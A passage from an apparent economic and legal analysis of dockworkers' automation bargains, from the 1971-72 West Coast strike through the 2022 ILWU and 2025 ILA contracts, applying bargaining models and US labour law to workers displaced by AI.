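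By January the employers had accepted a tax of $1 a long ton (2,240 pounds) on containers that non-ILWU workers packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. They wanted to use the proceeds to finance the pay guarantee, while the union wanted additional benefits. The two sides also disagreed about the size of the guarantee fund and the starting date of the wage rise. On 21 January Nixon asked Congress to impose arbitration. The negotiators settled on 8 February, and by Boyden's account Congress passed the bill the next day. The members ratified the contract by 6,803 votes to 2,761, and the strike ended after 134 days.

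### What the strikers got

The federal Pay Board voted 8 to 6 on 16 March to cut the first-year rise from 72 cents to 42. The PMA describes this as a reduction from 15.7 to 10 per cent, while Keesling gives 20.9 to 14.9 per cent, apparently counting benefits as well as wages. Four of the board's five labour members resigned. Boyden writes that Bridges had threatened a new strike if the board cut the contract "by one cent", but he did not call one.

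The union then asked the employers to hold the missing 30 cents in a separate account until wage controls ended, but the Pay Board forbade it. The men did not recover the 30 cents until June 1974, after controls had expired and they had stopped work for a day. At the hours they were working, the delay cost them roughly $11 million before overtime.

The table compares the positions on the eve of the strike with the outcome.

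| | Employers' offer, 28 June 1971 | Union's demand, 29 June 1971 | Settlement, February 1972 | After the Pay Board and courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year rise | 50 cents | 85 cents | 72 cents | 42 cents |
| Second-year rise | 35 cents | 75 cents | 40 cents | 40 cents |
| Weekly guarantee, A men | 35 hours | 40 hours | 36 hours | 36 hours, with a tighter first-year cost limit |
| Weekly guarantee, B men | None recorded | 35 hours | 18 hours | 18 hours, with the same limit |
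| Paid holidays | 4 | 10 | None | None |
| Container tax | None recorded | None recorded | $1 a long ton | Blocked |

The longshoremen ended up with slightly lower wages over two years than the employers had offered before the strike, and they also lost the four paid holidays. The PMA estimated that they gave up $45 million in wages and benefits during the first 100 days, which comes to about $3,000 each. But they gained a guarantee for B men, better pensions, and cover for prescription drugs and adult dental care. Accepting the June offer would not necessarily have been safer, because the wage controls might have reduced its later increases.

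### The container tax in court

The tax would have had little effect on where companies packed their containers, because a shipping line would have paid less than $20 on a container with 20 tons of cargo. On the East Coast, a rule from the ILA's 1968–69 strike settlement let longshoremen unpack and reload many containers that other workers had packed within 50 miles of a port. According to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *National Labor Relations Board v. ILA*, an employer who wanted to avoid this had to pay $1,000. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that about 80 per cent of containers still crossed the piers intact under the East Coast rules.

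If a fifth of the West Coast's container tonnage in 1970 had been taxable, the tax would have raised less than $2 million a year. That could have paid for part of the employers' $5.2 million liability for the pay guarantee, but it could not have replaced the packing work.

The ILWU and PMA announced on 15 May 1972 that they were putting the revised contract into effect. But the next day, after a complaint from freight companies that used Teamsters, a federal judge ruled against the tax and the new restrictions on container work. The two sides went back to their 1969 rules, and in June a judge ruled against those too.

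The legal question was whether the union was preserving its members' work or taking someone else's. Federal law generally prohibits an employer and a union from agreeing that the employer will stop doing business with another company, but allows such an agreement if it preserves the members' traditional work. In 1974 the National Labor Relations Board decided that packing containers was not traditional longshore work. After the Supreme Court took a broader view of traditional work in the ILA's case in 1980, the board reconsidered and ruled in 1986 that packing a container was the functional equivalent of building loads on pallets, so the 1969 rule was lawful for containers belonging to PMA lines. Silberman's court upheld that ruling in 1987 and asked the board to explain why other lines' containers should be treated differently.

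The union had been partly right about the law, but longshore hours had halved a decade earlier. An agreement between the ILWU and the PMA still does not settle who gets the work. In *Int'l Longshore & Warehouse Union v. NLRB*, Christen (2026) upheld an award of terminal maintenance work to the Machinists' union, although both the ILWU and the PMA objected.

### Whether the bargain had failed

Boyden thought the strike showed that the union had made a bad bargain. In his view, the union had traded control of the job for retirement bonuses, and the employers had used the resulting profits to buy the container equipment that eliminated the work. He would have kept the workforce and shortened its hours with no loss of pay. He also pointed out that the ILA still used 18 men for work that 12 ILWU men did, though the number of registered longshoremen had fallen much faster on the ILA's coasts.

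Fairley called the longshoremen's losses a "temporary setback" and blamed them more on unexpected developments than on the design of the 1960 agreement. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2021) likewise treats the strike as evidence that the union was still powerful.

Fairley's defence depends on whether anyone could have foreseen the containers. In the California Cartage case, the company argued that the ILWU had sold all future claims to container work in 1960. Silberman disagreed, noting that the agreement never uses the word "container" and that all the parties accepted that nobody in 1960 or 1966 could have fully appreciated the effect of containers. He wrote that unions would be "extremely reluctant to accept any technological innovations" if accepting a machine meant giving up every later claim.

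That is a good defence of the 1960 negotiators but a weaker one of the 1966 contract. The union could have seen that a five-year contract without an income guarantee was risky, even without predicting how many containers would arrive. It could have asked for larger payments if hours fell below a certain level. Instead, the men had no guarantee when hours dropped in 1970 and had to strike to get one back.

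The union repaired much of the agreement between 1972 and 1974. In July 1972 an arbitrator limited each steady man to 22 days a month and six days a week. The ILWU's contract for 2022 to 2028 still has separate sections on steady skilled men. In June 1973 the two sides agreed on a new contract three weeks early, without a strike. It introduced paid holidays and barred any reduction in the registered workforce except by attrition, unless both sides agreed that circumstances were unusual.

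These repairs were possible because the employers needed the longshoremen to load ships and so had to keep bargaining with them. Control over packing was harder to recover because the work had moved to places where other companies and another union had claims to it that the PMA could not waive.

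## Port automation bargains since then, on both coasts

At the end of the 1990s, the West Coast's marine clerks, who belonged to the ILWU, still tracked containers with clipboards, while ports elsewhere used scanners and satellite positioning. According to Greenberg, in *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions*, employers failed to win the union's agreement to new systems in the 1996 and 1999 contract talks. The union agreed in 2002 in return for much the same things as in 1960, retirement money and a promise that its members would keep their jobs.

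### Computers for the clerks, 2002

The 2002 talks led to a ten-day shutdown of West Coast ports and the first Taft-Hartley injunction in 30 years, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Summary Letter* (2019) to Los Angeles harbour officials. The six-year settlement let employers install computers to track containers and assign work, and cameras and optical scanners to record trucks at the gate.

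At least 400 clerks would lose their positions. The employers agreed to retrain them and guaranteed every unionised dockworker a job until retirement, but did not have to replace clerks who retired. A union spokesman said clerks with no work would "get paid anyway".

The pension after 35 years' service rose from $39,900 to $63,000 a year. The employers also stopped trying to cut health benefits, although they expected the annual cost to rise from $220 million to about $500 million. Members ratified the contract by roughly 7,400 votes to 900, a much wider margin than in 1960.

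The agreement gave the ILWU the work of planning ship, rail and yard operations, which put about 100 non-union planners in other states at risk of losing their jobs. Thirty of the 37 planners at one company in Salt Lake City asked the National Labor Relations Board to block the deal. Greenberg reports that the ILWU thought the work should always have belonged to the union and did not intend to offer the planners jobs. Like the B men in 1960, the planners had no vote on a bargain that changed their work.

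### Robots in exchange for repair work, 2008

Before the 2008 talks, officials from both sides toured automated terminals in Europe, Australia and Virginia, so the union understood what it was trading away much better than it had in 1960.

The 2008 contract recognised the employers' right to build "fully mechanized and robotic-operated marine terminals" and acknowledged that these would displace longshore workers. In return, the ILWU gained jurisdiction over maintaining and repairing the new equipment. The contract called this work the "functional equivalent" of traditional longshore work, a phrase the labour board had used in 1986 about packing containers. An arbitrator later described the exchange as a "quid pro quo".

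Repair work was a less certain form of compensation than money. Employers could transfer only work they controlled, and the contract exempted terminals where other arrangements already applied. The 2022 list of full and partial exemptions had 18 entries. Even at terminals that were not exempt, another union could claim the work, as the Machinists did in the case that an appeals court decided in 2026. Members also had to learn the trade. In the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork at the San Pedro Bay Port* (2024), a labour representative calls the prospect of more mechanics' jobs an "empty promise" because very few workers had retrained successfully.

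TraPac in Los Angeles introduced automated equipment in 2014, and the Long Beach Container Terminal did so in 2016. In 2019 the Los Angeles longshore local tried to stop a third project, at APM Terminals, by appealing against its coastal permit, although the ILWU had already sold employers the right to automate. The Pacific Maritime Association called the appeal an attempt to get around the contract, and noted that the union had never challenged that right in arbitration. APM Terminals had automated equipment by 2021.

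### The 2022–23 contract

The employers already had the right to use robots, so the union bargained over how many people must work alongside them. The two sides took 13 months to agree on a contract, which union members approved by three to one. The contract expires on 1 July 2028.

Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *ILWU/PMA Pacific Coast Longshore and Clerks' Agreement Memorandum of Understanding* (2022), a newly automated terminal must employ at least:

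- one mechanic for each ship-to-shore or rail crane
- one for every two automated stacking cranes or straddle carriers (vehicles that lift and carry containers)
- one for every four driverless vehicles.

A terminal with 10 ship-to-shore cranes, 40 stacking cranes and 40 driverless vehicles would need 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 mechanics. The contract also set minimum numbers of remote crane operators and "automation clerks", who handle problems the automated equipment cannot resolve.

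These minimums are weaker than they look. The 40 mechanics are the total for all shifts, and the employer may lay some off if cargo declines. Four terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach keep their existing staffing agreements, even if they add more machines.

Other limits are firmer. Employers may not run cargo equipment remotely from outside the terminal. Until the contract expires, they also may not replace longshore workers with machines that install or remove the locking cones between containers.

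An employer that fails to assign or defend the ILWU's work can lose its right to introduce new technology at every terminal it uses on the coast until it corrects the violation. The 1960 agreement, by contrast, imposed its largest penalties on the union.

The contract's only requirement on artificial intelligence is that the two sides discuss and address any new methods that use it. One longshore worker objected to companies using records of crane operators' movements to train AI, telling the UCLA Labor Center, "I don't think I gave you permission to steal my skill". The clause lets the union raise that complaint but does not require employers to pay for the data.

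Wages and pensions rose too. The pension figures in the table, except those in the last row, are for people who retire under the current contract.

| | Before July 2022 | From July 2026 | From July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic hourly wage | $46.23 | $58.85 | $60.85 |
| Monthly pension per year of service | $215 | $240 | $255 |
| Annual pension after 37 years | $95,460 | $106,560 | $113,220 |
| Monthly pension per year of service, if retired before July 1999 | $104 | $127 | $130 |

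Most retirees receive much less than the maximum. In 2024 the plan paid $39.1 million a month to 9,392 people, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* (2025). They received an average of about $50,000 a year, when the maximum was $97,680. Until June 2027, workers with ten years' service can retire from age 59½ without the usual reduction for leaving before 62.

The Pay Guarantee Plan, set up in 1972, now covers up to 40 hours' pay a week. The employers' liability was $60 million in the first year of the contract and is $50 million in each later year. At the basic wage, a worker with no earnings could claim $2,354 a week, so $50 million would pay only about 410 such workers for a year. The contract covers more than 20,000 people, so the plan is still as exposed to a sudden collapse in work as it was in the 1970s.

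### Royalties and guaranteed income in the East

The ILA first resisted containers in November 1958, when its New York members stopped handling those that non-members had loaded away from the pier. They resumed work after employers assured an arbitrator that containers would eliminate no jobs during the current contract. A new contract in December 1959 kept the standard 20-man gang and left payment for containers packed away from the pier to later talks, which failed.

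On 22 November 1960, five weeks after the West Coast signing, arbitrators ordered New York employers to pay a royalty on cargo in containers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972), the rate was between 35 cents and $1 a gross ton, depending on how much of the ship was fitted for containers.

A royalty rises with the use of the technology, unlike the West Coast's fixed sum. At New York's rates, the West Coast's 494,000 tons of container cargo in 1960 would have raised less than $500,000, compared with the $5 million a year that employers there had just promised. The 8.7 million tons in 1970 would have raised between $3 million and $8.7 million, compared with a fixed payment of $6.9 million.

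The ILA bargained away its gang sizes later and more slowly than the ILWU did. In early 1965, after two strikes and a vote rejecting the first version of the deal, New York members agreed to reduce general cargo gangs to 18 men in 1966 and 17 in 1967. In return, eligible workers were guaranteed 1,600 hours of work or pay a year, about 31 hours a week.

In the 1968–69 talks, New York employers offered to guarantee 2,080 hours a year, or 40 hours a week. Employers in other ports said they could not afford this, so the workers who most needed a guarantee could easily have been in ports where employers could not pay for one. Despite the ILA's gains, its registered workforce shrank much faster than the ILWU's during the 1960s.

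### The 2024 strike and the 2025 contract

By 2024 the ILA's contract barred semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing and worker protections, according to Fortune (2024). The union said it was "steadfastly against" any automation, full or partial, that would hurt existing jobs. In October it struck East and Gulf coast ports for three days. Fortune (2025) puts the number of strikers at 45,000, while Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* puts it at 20,000.

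The strike won a 62 per cent pay rise over six years, from $39 to $63 an hour at the top of the scale, but left automation unsettled. Talks on automation broke down in November, and in December President-elect Trump publicly backed the union's position. The employers' association, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), reached an agreement with the ILA in January 2025, a week before a second strike deadline.

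The contract bars fully automated terminals and equipment. Supply Chain Dive reports that the contract defines these as "devoid of human interaction". Employers must consult the union earlier, before they buy equipment or software. They can introduce semi-automated cranes, but must add one job for each crane, including those already in use. If the two sides cannot agree on a new technology, an arbitrator decides.

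The ILA's president, Harold Daggett, said the contract provided "full protections against automation", but the terms allow much of what the union had opposed. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, cranes make part of each movement automatically, and one person can operate several by video. The extra jobs will be in maintenance, and Labor Notes points out that the terminal will still need fewer people than a conventional one. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it already had.

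The new contract also increased royalties. Employers had been keeping half of the royalty on tonnage above a limit, and the contract restored payment on the full tonnage. At busy ports this could be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each worker.

The table compares the two coasts. The ILA wage figures come from USMX's *Master Contract*.

| | West Coast, to July 2028 | East and Gulf coasts, to September 2030 |
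|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Allowed, within staffing and other limits | Barred |
| Semi-automated cranes | Allowed, within the same limits | Allowed by agreement or arbitration |
| Staffing | Minimum crews at newly automated terminals | One added job per semi-automated crane |
| Basic hourly wage, December 2026 | $58.85 | $54 |
| Starting hourly wage, December 2026 | $42.40 | $30 |

The ILA's refusal keeps out, at least until 2030, the driverless vehicles and fully automated cranes that operate in Long Beach. It also helped win more money and some extra jobs. But it did not stop employers from reducing the labour needed for each container.

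### Jobs at the automated terminals

The California legislature ordered a study of automation at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, and a panel that included the ILWU and the PMA guided it. The resulting UCLA Labor Center report compares two studies from 2022.

The Economic Roundtable, a Los Angeles research firm, studied TraPac and the Long Beach Container Terminal. It measured the hours of dock work per container and the ratio of work on ships to work on land, which is easier to automate. It estimated that automation had eliminated between 572 and 627 jobs, or 4.4 to 4.8 per cent of the two ports' roughly 13,000 dockworkers.

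The Los Angeles County Economic Development Corporation, a business-development body, simulated ten years of further automation. It assumed that employers would automate 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the jobs at risk and that productivity would rise by 10 per cent. It still predicted between 3,480 and 6,450 fewer jobs than without automation. The productivity assumption was generous, since productivity had fallen by 7 to 15 per cent at other ports.

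The Economic Roundtable's estimate is better evidence of what has already happened because it starts from work at real terminals, whereas the simulation's results depend heavily on its assumptions. The two organisations also disagreed about policy. The Economic Roundtable recommended fees for displaced workers and taxes on automated equipment, while the development corporation treated automation as inevitable and emphasised retraining.

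The employers use different figures. The Pacific Maritime Association, which was defending the APM Terminals project at the time, wrote in its 2019 letter that ILWU jobs at the two ports had grown by more than 60 per cent since 2002, and that longshore workers' average annual wages had risen from $107,781 to $171,110. These figures show that employment grew, but not that automation caused the growth, because trade was also growing and the first automated terminal did not open until 2014.

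A terminal can also gain work while the port as a whole loses it. Suppose automation cuts the hours needed per container by 40 per cent, and the terminal doubles its traffic by taking cargo from its neighbours. Its hours rise by 20 per cent (2 × 0.6 = 1.2), but the neighbours lose more hours than it gains. Something similar may have happened here, since the two automated terminals doubled their share of the ports' containers, from 9 to 18 per cent, mostly by drawing cargo from conventional terminals.

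Automated terminals may give employers smaller gains to share than relaxed work rules did in the 1960s. Moody's, the credit-rating firm, reported 25 to 30 crane moves an hour at some automated terminals, compared with 30 to 40 at conventional ones, though operators could still save on labour. One terminal operator told the UCLA Labor Center, "I don't want to be the guinea pig". The public also paid for much of the construction. The Port of Long Beach spent $1.4 billion on infrastructure for its automated terminal, and the Port of Los Angeles provided most of the $700 million invested at TraPac.

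### Why the employers kept paying

The ILWU could make similar deals in 2002 and 2008 because it still represented nearly everyone who handled cargo on the West Coast, and because each contract covered particular technologies. Permission to use scanners, for example, did not settle who would repair robots. The union also used each deal to claim work that the next technology would create. Its position weakened once it conceded a general right to automate, and it has since bargained mainly over staffing and pay.

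The payments were also small compared with the trade they protected. In 2002 West Coast ports were handling about $300 billion of container cargo a year. The expected rise of $280 million in annual health costs was large for 10,500 union members, but it was less than 0.1 per cent of the value of that cargo.

Growth in trade made the job guarantees cheaper to keep. Container traffic at Los Angeles and Long Beach rose by more than 30 per cent between 2015 and 2021, and the ILWU workforce there grew by 11 per cent. Employers could therefore use fewer hours per container without supporting many idle workers. The guarantees would be much harder to keep during a long fall in trade.

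Strikes remain a threat. In November 2026 a dispute over a contract for about 250 security guards, who belong to an ILWU local, threatened terminals that handle 85 per cent of Long Beach's cargo and 33 per cent of Los Angeles's. Thousands of other dockworkers might have refused to cross the guards' picket lines, according to *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port Strike* (Schuler, 2026). *Watchmen Reach Tentative Deal at LA, Long Beach Ports* (MyNewsLA, 2026) reported that the PMA and the local averted the strike by reaching a tentative deal on 21 November.

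## What gives workers the power to be paid for change

The 250 port security guards had leverage in November 2026 because other dockworkers might have honoured their picket lines. If 250 call-centre staff went on strike, their employer could send the calls to another site or to software. Economists usually explain this kind of difference by what each side would have if they never reached a deal.

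### The bargaining model

The standard model comes from a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash. Each side gets what it would have without a deal, plus a share of what the two gain by agreeing. For the workers:

W = w + s × (T − w − e)

W is what the workers end up with. Without a deal, the workers would have w and the employer would have e. With a deal, they have T between them, and s is the workers' share of the gain from the deal. In the simplest version s is one half, but a side that can hold out longer usually gets more.

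Suppose a new system would save an employer $100 million and cost its workers $40 million in lost earnings. Introducing it would leave the two sides together $60 million better off, however they divide the money. The table shows the results, in millions of dollars compared with today, if they equally split the gain from agreeing.

| | Union can block the system | Union cannot block it | Union can only strike | Union strikes, AI does part of the work |
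|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer without a deal | 0 | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Workers without a deal | 0 | −40 | −50 | −50 |
| Gain from agreeing | 60 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| **Payment to workers** | **70** | **0** | **5** | **0** |
| Employer's final result | 30 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Workers' final result | 30 | −40 | −35 | −40 |

A union that can block the system gets $70 million, of which $40 million makes up its members' losses and $30 million is their half of the gain. If the union cannot block it, the technology and the harm to workers are the same, but the employer saves the full $100 million without a deal and has no reason to pay.

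In the third case the union cannot keep the system out, but it can call a strike that costs the employer $20 million and the strikers $10 million. That threat is worth only $5 million to the workers, half the difference between the two losses. In the last case AI does enough of the strikers' work to halve the employer's loss. A strike would then cost each side $10 million, so threatening one would gain the workers nothing.

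The model simplifies real bargaining by assuming that both sides know these amounts, which was far from true in 1960, and that neither would turn down a profitable deal out of anger or principle. But it explains why a large loss is not enough by itself to get workers compensated.

### What the longshoremen could withhold

The ILWU had five advantages in 1960: work rules that employers would pay to change, a say in who could work on the docks, one contract for the whole coast, ports that employers could not avoid or replace, and employers who could pay jointly. The first four made it expensive for employers to go without a deal. Joint payment made a deal easier for each company to accept, because its competitors paid too.

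### Union membership in jobs exposed to AI

Most workers whose jobs AI might take have no union to bargain for them. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), 10.0 per cent of US employees belonged to a union in 2025, and only 5.9 per cent in the private sector. The rate was 0.8 per cent in finance, 3.7 per cent in computer and mathematical jobs, 6.6 per cent in arts and media, 8.7 per cent in office support and 12.0 per cent among healthcare practitioners.

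Unionstats' *Union Membership, Coverage, Density and Employment by Occupation* gives 2024 figures for individual jobs. "Covered" includes people who work under a union contract without being members.

| Occupation | Employees | Union members | Members, per cent | Covered, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 2,058,000 | 25,000 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Computer programmers | 335,000 | 8,000 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
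| Customer service representatives | 2,642,000 | 109,000 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Writers and authors | 142,000 | 8,000 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| General office clerks | 1,202,000 | 120,000 | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| Registered nurses | 3,531,000 | 625,000 | 17.7 | 19.7 |

Excluding the nurses, about 270,000 of these 6.4 million workers, or 4 per cent, belong to a union. The figure for writers is rough because it comes from only 132 survey responses, and it leaves out the self-employed. Membership was higher in some smaller occupations, at about 20 per cent for journalists and 14 per cent for translators, though these samples were even smaller.

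About half of union members work for the government. Labor Notes' *Unions Held the Line in 2025 Membership Numbers* warns that the federal count does not yet reflect the full effect of the Trump administration's actions against public workers. The figures may therefore overstate the power of some of these members.

An average also hides how unevenly unions are spread. Nearly every nurse in one hospital may belong to a union while the hospital across the road has no union. The first hospital's nurses can bargain effectively over its plans, but patients and investment can move to the second. The ILWU did not have this problem because its contract covered the competing ports too. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high membership is sometimes not enough, and recommends bargaining across whole industries.

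### Whether employers can manage without them

Membership matters less if an employer can easily get someone or something else to do the work. The table gives broad judgements about typical jobs.

| | Workers' control of the labour supply | Moving the work elsewhere | Using AI to keep output going in a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longshoremen in 1960 | Strong, through the hall and register | Very hard | Not possible |
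| Programmers | Weak | Easy | Largely possible, except for unusual failures in old systems |
| Customer service staff | Weak | Easy | Largely possible for routine enquiries |
| Writers | Weak, except in parts of film and television | Easy, except for well-known authors | Largely possible for routine copy, much less for original reporting |
| Clerks | Weak in most private firms | Easy, except at public counters | Largely possible for forms and records |
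| Nurses | Moderate, because the job needs a licence | Hard for bedside care | Possible for notes and scheduling, but not for physical care |

Programmers also have less leverage than longshoremen because software generally keeps running after the people who wrote it walk out, while ships stop when longshoremen stop work. The employer may lose months of new features and still serve every customer. A strike during a launch or a serious breakdown would do more damage, but the union cannot count on either happening when its contract expires.

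Nurses come closest to the longshoremen's position. A hospital cannot send bedside care abroad, and temporary nurses are expensive. But nurses' power mostly protects the physical part of their job. If AI takes over the paperwork, a hospital might need fewer nurses for the same number of patients, unless a law or contract sets the ratio.

Few of these workers have rules like those the longshoremen sold. A programmer's employer can usually change the tools, the size of the team and how the team works without asking anyone. Most of these industries also have nothing like the PMA. A software company that compensated its staff would bear a cost its competitors avoided, and a new company could start with AI and hardly any staff.

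Subcontracting can also separate workers from the company with the money. Writers and design analysts employed by the contractor Accenture do work for Google, and their union won certification in 2023. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026), the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) ruled in April 2026 that both companies had to bargain with the union. The ruling also allowed Google to challenge its employer status in court. Almost three years after certification, the workers were still trying to get Google to bargain.

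### When the law requires bargaining

US law can require an employer to negotiate before it replaces workers, but only if the workers have a union. Under the National Labor Relations Act, private employers must bargain in good faith over the terms and conditions of employment. Other laws cover government workers.

Bargaining over a decision takes place before the employer makes it. Bargaining over its effects deals with matters such as severance pay, retraining and the order of layoffs. Employers almost always have to bargain over effects, but by then the union has little to offer, because the change will go ahead anyway.

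Two Supreme Court cases set out when an employer must bargain over the decision itself. In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's. The Court held that the company should have bargained first, since the work stayed the same and the company wanted to cut labour costs. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company stopped serving one customer and dismissed the staff who worked there. The Court held that an employer did not have to bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons. In *Otis Elevator* (1984), the NLRB made the test whether a decision was based on labour costs or on a change in the nature or direction of the business.

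An insurer that uses AI to process the same claims with fewer clerks looks much like the company in *Fibreboard*. A manufacturer that uses AI to invent a new product has a good argument that it is changing direction. But many projects both save labour and offer something new. A chatbot may be cheaper than a call centre and also answer customers at night, and the union will rarely know which of these motivated the managers. One proposed solution is to look at cause instead of motive. If AI led directly to layoffs, the employer would have to bargain unless it could prove that labour costs had played no part.

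Earlier technology cases mostly favour unions. The NLRB twice ruled that employers had to bargain before automating printing work, although both rulings came before 1981. Later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected a cinema operator's claim that new technology had made its projectionists unnecessary. The operator had laid them off years after introducing the technology, so the court concluded that it only wanted to save on labour. Bloomberg Law's *Company Must Bargain Over Security Cameras, NLRB Judge Says* (2025) reports a ruling that a construction company should have bargained before putting surveillance cameras in its vehicles. The cameras replaced nobody, so the ruling helps unions only indirectly in disputes over AI layoffs.

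By early 2026 the NLRB had not decided a case about layoffs caused by AI. Unions had begun to withdraw novel cases because they feared that President Trump's appointees would set a bad precedent. The Economic Policy Institute's *After a year without a quorum, the NLRB is starting to roll* says the board also went 345 days without enough members to decide cases, after Trump fired a member.

An employer may also argue that the union has already given up its right to bargain, usually by signing a contract with a broad clause on management's rights. The NLRB made this argument easier to win in 2019, then reversed itself in December 2024 in a case about a waste company, Endurance Environmental Solutions. After that decision, an employer had to show that the union had clearly given up the right in question, according to the NLRB's *Board Returns to ‘Clear and Unmistakable Waiver’ Standard*. A general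 clause that never mentioned AI would probably not be enough.

Unions cannot depend on that standard lasting. According to Law360's *Endurance Environmental Solutions, LLC v. NLRB*, in June 2025 the NLRB was defending it before the appeals court in Washington, which had long doubted it. The Senate later confirmed a third Republican member, and the board would probably reconsider many Biden-era precedents, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*. The new majority's first reversal, in September 2026, concerned discipline for workers' outbursts and did not change the bargaining rules.

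Penalties for refusing to bargain can be light too, especially when a union is new. An employer that disputes a union's certification can refuse to bargain and let the courts decide. In February 2026, the board decided not to make such employers compensate workers for the lost opportunity to bargain (Zhang and Grow, 2026, *NLRB Declines to Overrule Ex‑Cell‑O*). According to Franczek's *NLRB Declines to Expand Remedies in Refusal to Bargain Cases*, an employer that loses must start bargaining and post a notice, but owes no back pay based on a contract the two sides might have signed. If a company can install an AI system during the delay, it may gain more from the time than it spends on lawyers.

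Even when an employer clearly has a duty to bargain, neither side has to agree, and after a genuine deadlock the employer can usually put its final offer into effect. The law does give the union time, some information and a chance to cause disruption before the change. In the model, these workers fall somewhere between those who can block a system and those who can't.

A union can get more from its own contract. The Politico journalists' union contract required 60 days' notice, bargaining and human oversight before the company used AI in certain ways. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken these terms with two AI products, and Politico then shut both down, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). The terms were close to the longshoremen's work rules, because management would have to buy them out to use AI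 as it liked.

### What else workers could sell

Workers who cannot stop production may still have something an AI developer or employer needs. How much they can charge for it depends on whether the buyer needs it once or continually.

Writers, artists and programmers can sell consent to train on their work, at least where a developer legally needs it. But a developer can easily do without any one person's work. Suppose the work of 1,000 writers is worth $10 million to a developer, and leaving out any one of them would reduce its value by only $1,000. A writer who bargains alone and gets half of that receives $500. If all 1,000 refuse to sell separately, they can bargain over the whole $10 million, and half of that would give them $5,000 each. They would need something like the longshoremen's register to hold the group together, and the developer would have to be unable to find similar work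 elsewhere.

This consent loses most of its value after training. The developer has already used the work, and refusing to let it copy the text again does not remove what the model learned. Writers may still have legal claims over past use. They can also charge for new material, so a reporter who finds out something new each week is in a much better bargaining position than someone who has sold a lifetime's archive.

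The power to refuse the use of a voice or likeness can last longer, because a company may need permission each time it presents an imitation as a particular person. This mainly helps performers whom audiences recognise, since a company that wants only a pleasant voice can generate one that belongs to nobody. Requiring one person's permission also does little for others in the trade. In 2025 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a charge over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the video game *Fortnite*. The estate of James Earl Jones, the original actor, had agreed to the imitation, but the union objected that the company had not bargained over replacing the work of other performers.

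Employers also need know-how to make AI systems work. An experienced claims clerk knows which forms are usually wrong, which rules everyone ignores and when to ring the customer, and much of this is not in any manual. But once the clerk has explained the exceptions, or the employer has recorded enough of the clerk's decisions, the employer may no longer need the clerk. The employer may also own the emails, code and call recordings that contain this knowledge. Longshore workers have already objected to companies using records of crane operators' movements in this way. Clerks would do best to agree on a price for their knowledge before the project starts, or to ask for continuing payments if the work changes so often that the system needs regular corrections.

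A professional licence is more durable. Training an AI system on nurses' notes does not give it a nurse's legal authority, which only a change in the law can grant. But a licence protects a task rather than a number of jobs, so a hospital could have one nurse approve decisions that three used to make. California limits this by setting minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in hospitals, which work rather like the old rules on gang size. Employers can lobby to change these ratios, and their case will get stronger if AI proves safer than people at some tasks.

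Public trust is harder for workers to trade for compensation because they do not fully control it. Readers may trust a newspaper because people report and check its stories, and patients may want a nurse to explain a diagnosis. Staff can damage that trust by telling the public that management has replaced human judgement with unreliable software. This threat is strongest when the software makes visible mistakes, and it weakens as the software improves or as customers get used to it and choose the cheaper service.

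### Paying for cooperation

Some employers may pay for their workers' cooperation even when the workers cannot block the change. An AI system often works badly at first, and the people who use it can report its errors, correct them or quietly let them pass. Suppose the system in the earlier example would save $100 million with the workers' help but only $80 million without it. Their cooperation is then worth $20 million to the employer. If the two sides split that equally, the employer pays the workers $10 million, which reduces their loss from $40 million to $30 million.

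Employers may also pay to keep skilled staff, avoid bad publicity or discourage workers from forming a union. A promise of no layoffs could be especially useful to them, because workers who expect a system to replace them have good reason to withhold what they know. The employers of 1960 also paid partly for cooperation, but the longshoremen could have stopped the ships, so their case is weak evidence that employers will pay for these reasons alone.

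If the aim is to compensate people who lose their jobs, the payments would often go to the wrong people. An employer that needs help from 50 experienced clerks out of 500 could give each of the 50 a generous bonus and lay off most of the others with nothing extra. A union could insist on dividing the money more widely, but it would need enough control over its members to keep the 50 from making their own deals.

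Employers also need workers' help most while a system is new, so workers need some way to enforce promises that extend beyond that period. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* therefore argues for stronger bargaining rights to give workers "countervailing power". Even an established relationship with a union may not be enough. The Communications Workers of America won some AI protections from Microsoft in 2025, but later accused the company of laying off more than 400 unionised video game workers without negotiating, according to Law360's *CWA Says Microsoft Gutted Game Unions Without Negotiating*. AI may have had nothing to do with the layoffs, but an employer has little reason to pay for the cooperation of people it no longer wants to employ.

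## How fast work disappears and what attrition can absorb

A promise of no layoffs costs an employer little if enough workers leave voluntarily. West Coast employers kept that promise to A men for 17 years, during which the hours of dock work halved. Whether an employer adopting AI could do the same depends on how fast output and productivity grow and how many people leave each year.

### The test for a no-layoff promise

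Let *d* be the yearly growth in output, *g* the yearly growth in output per worker, and *a* the share of workers who leave each year. An employer with N workers will need N × (1 + d)/(1 + g) of them a year later, if each works the same hours. If it hires nobody, it will have N × (1 − a). It can therefore avoid layoffs as long as:

(1 + d)/(1 + g) ≥ 1 − a

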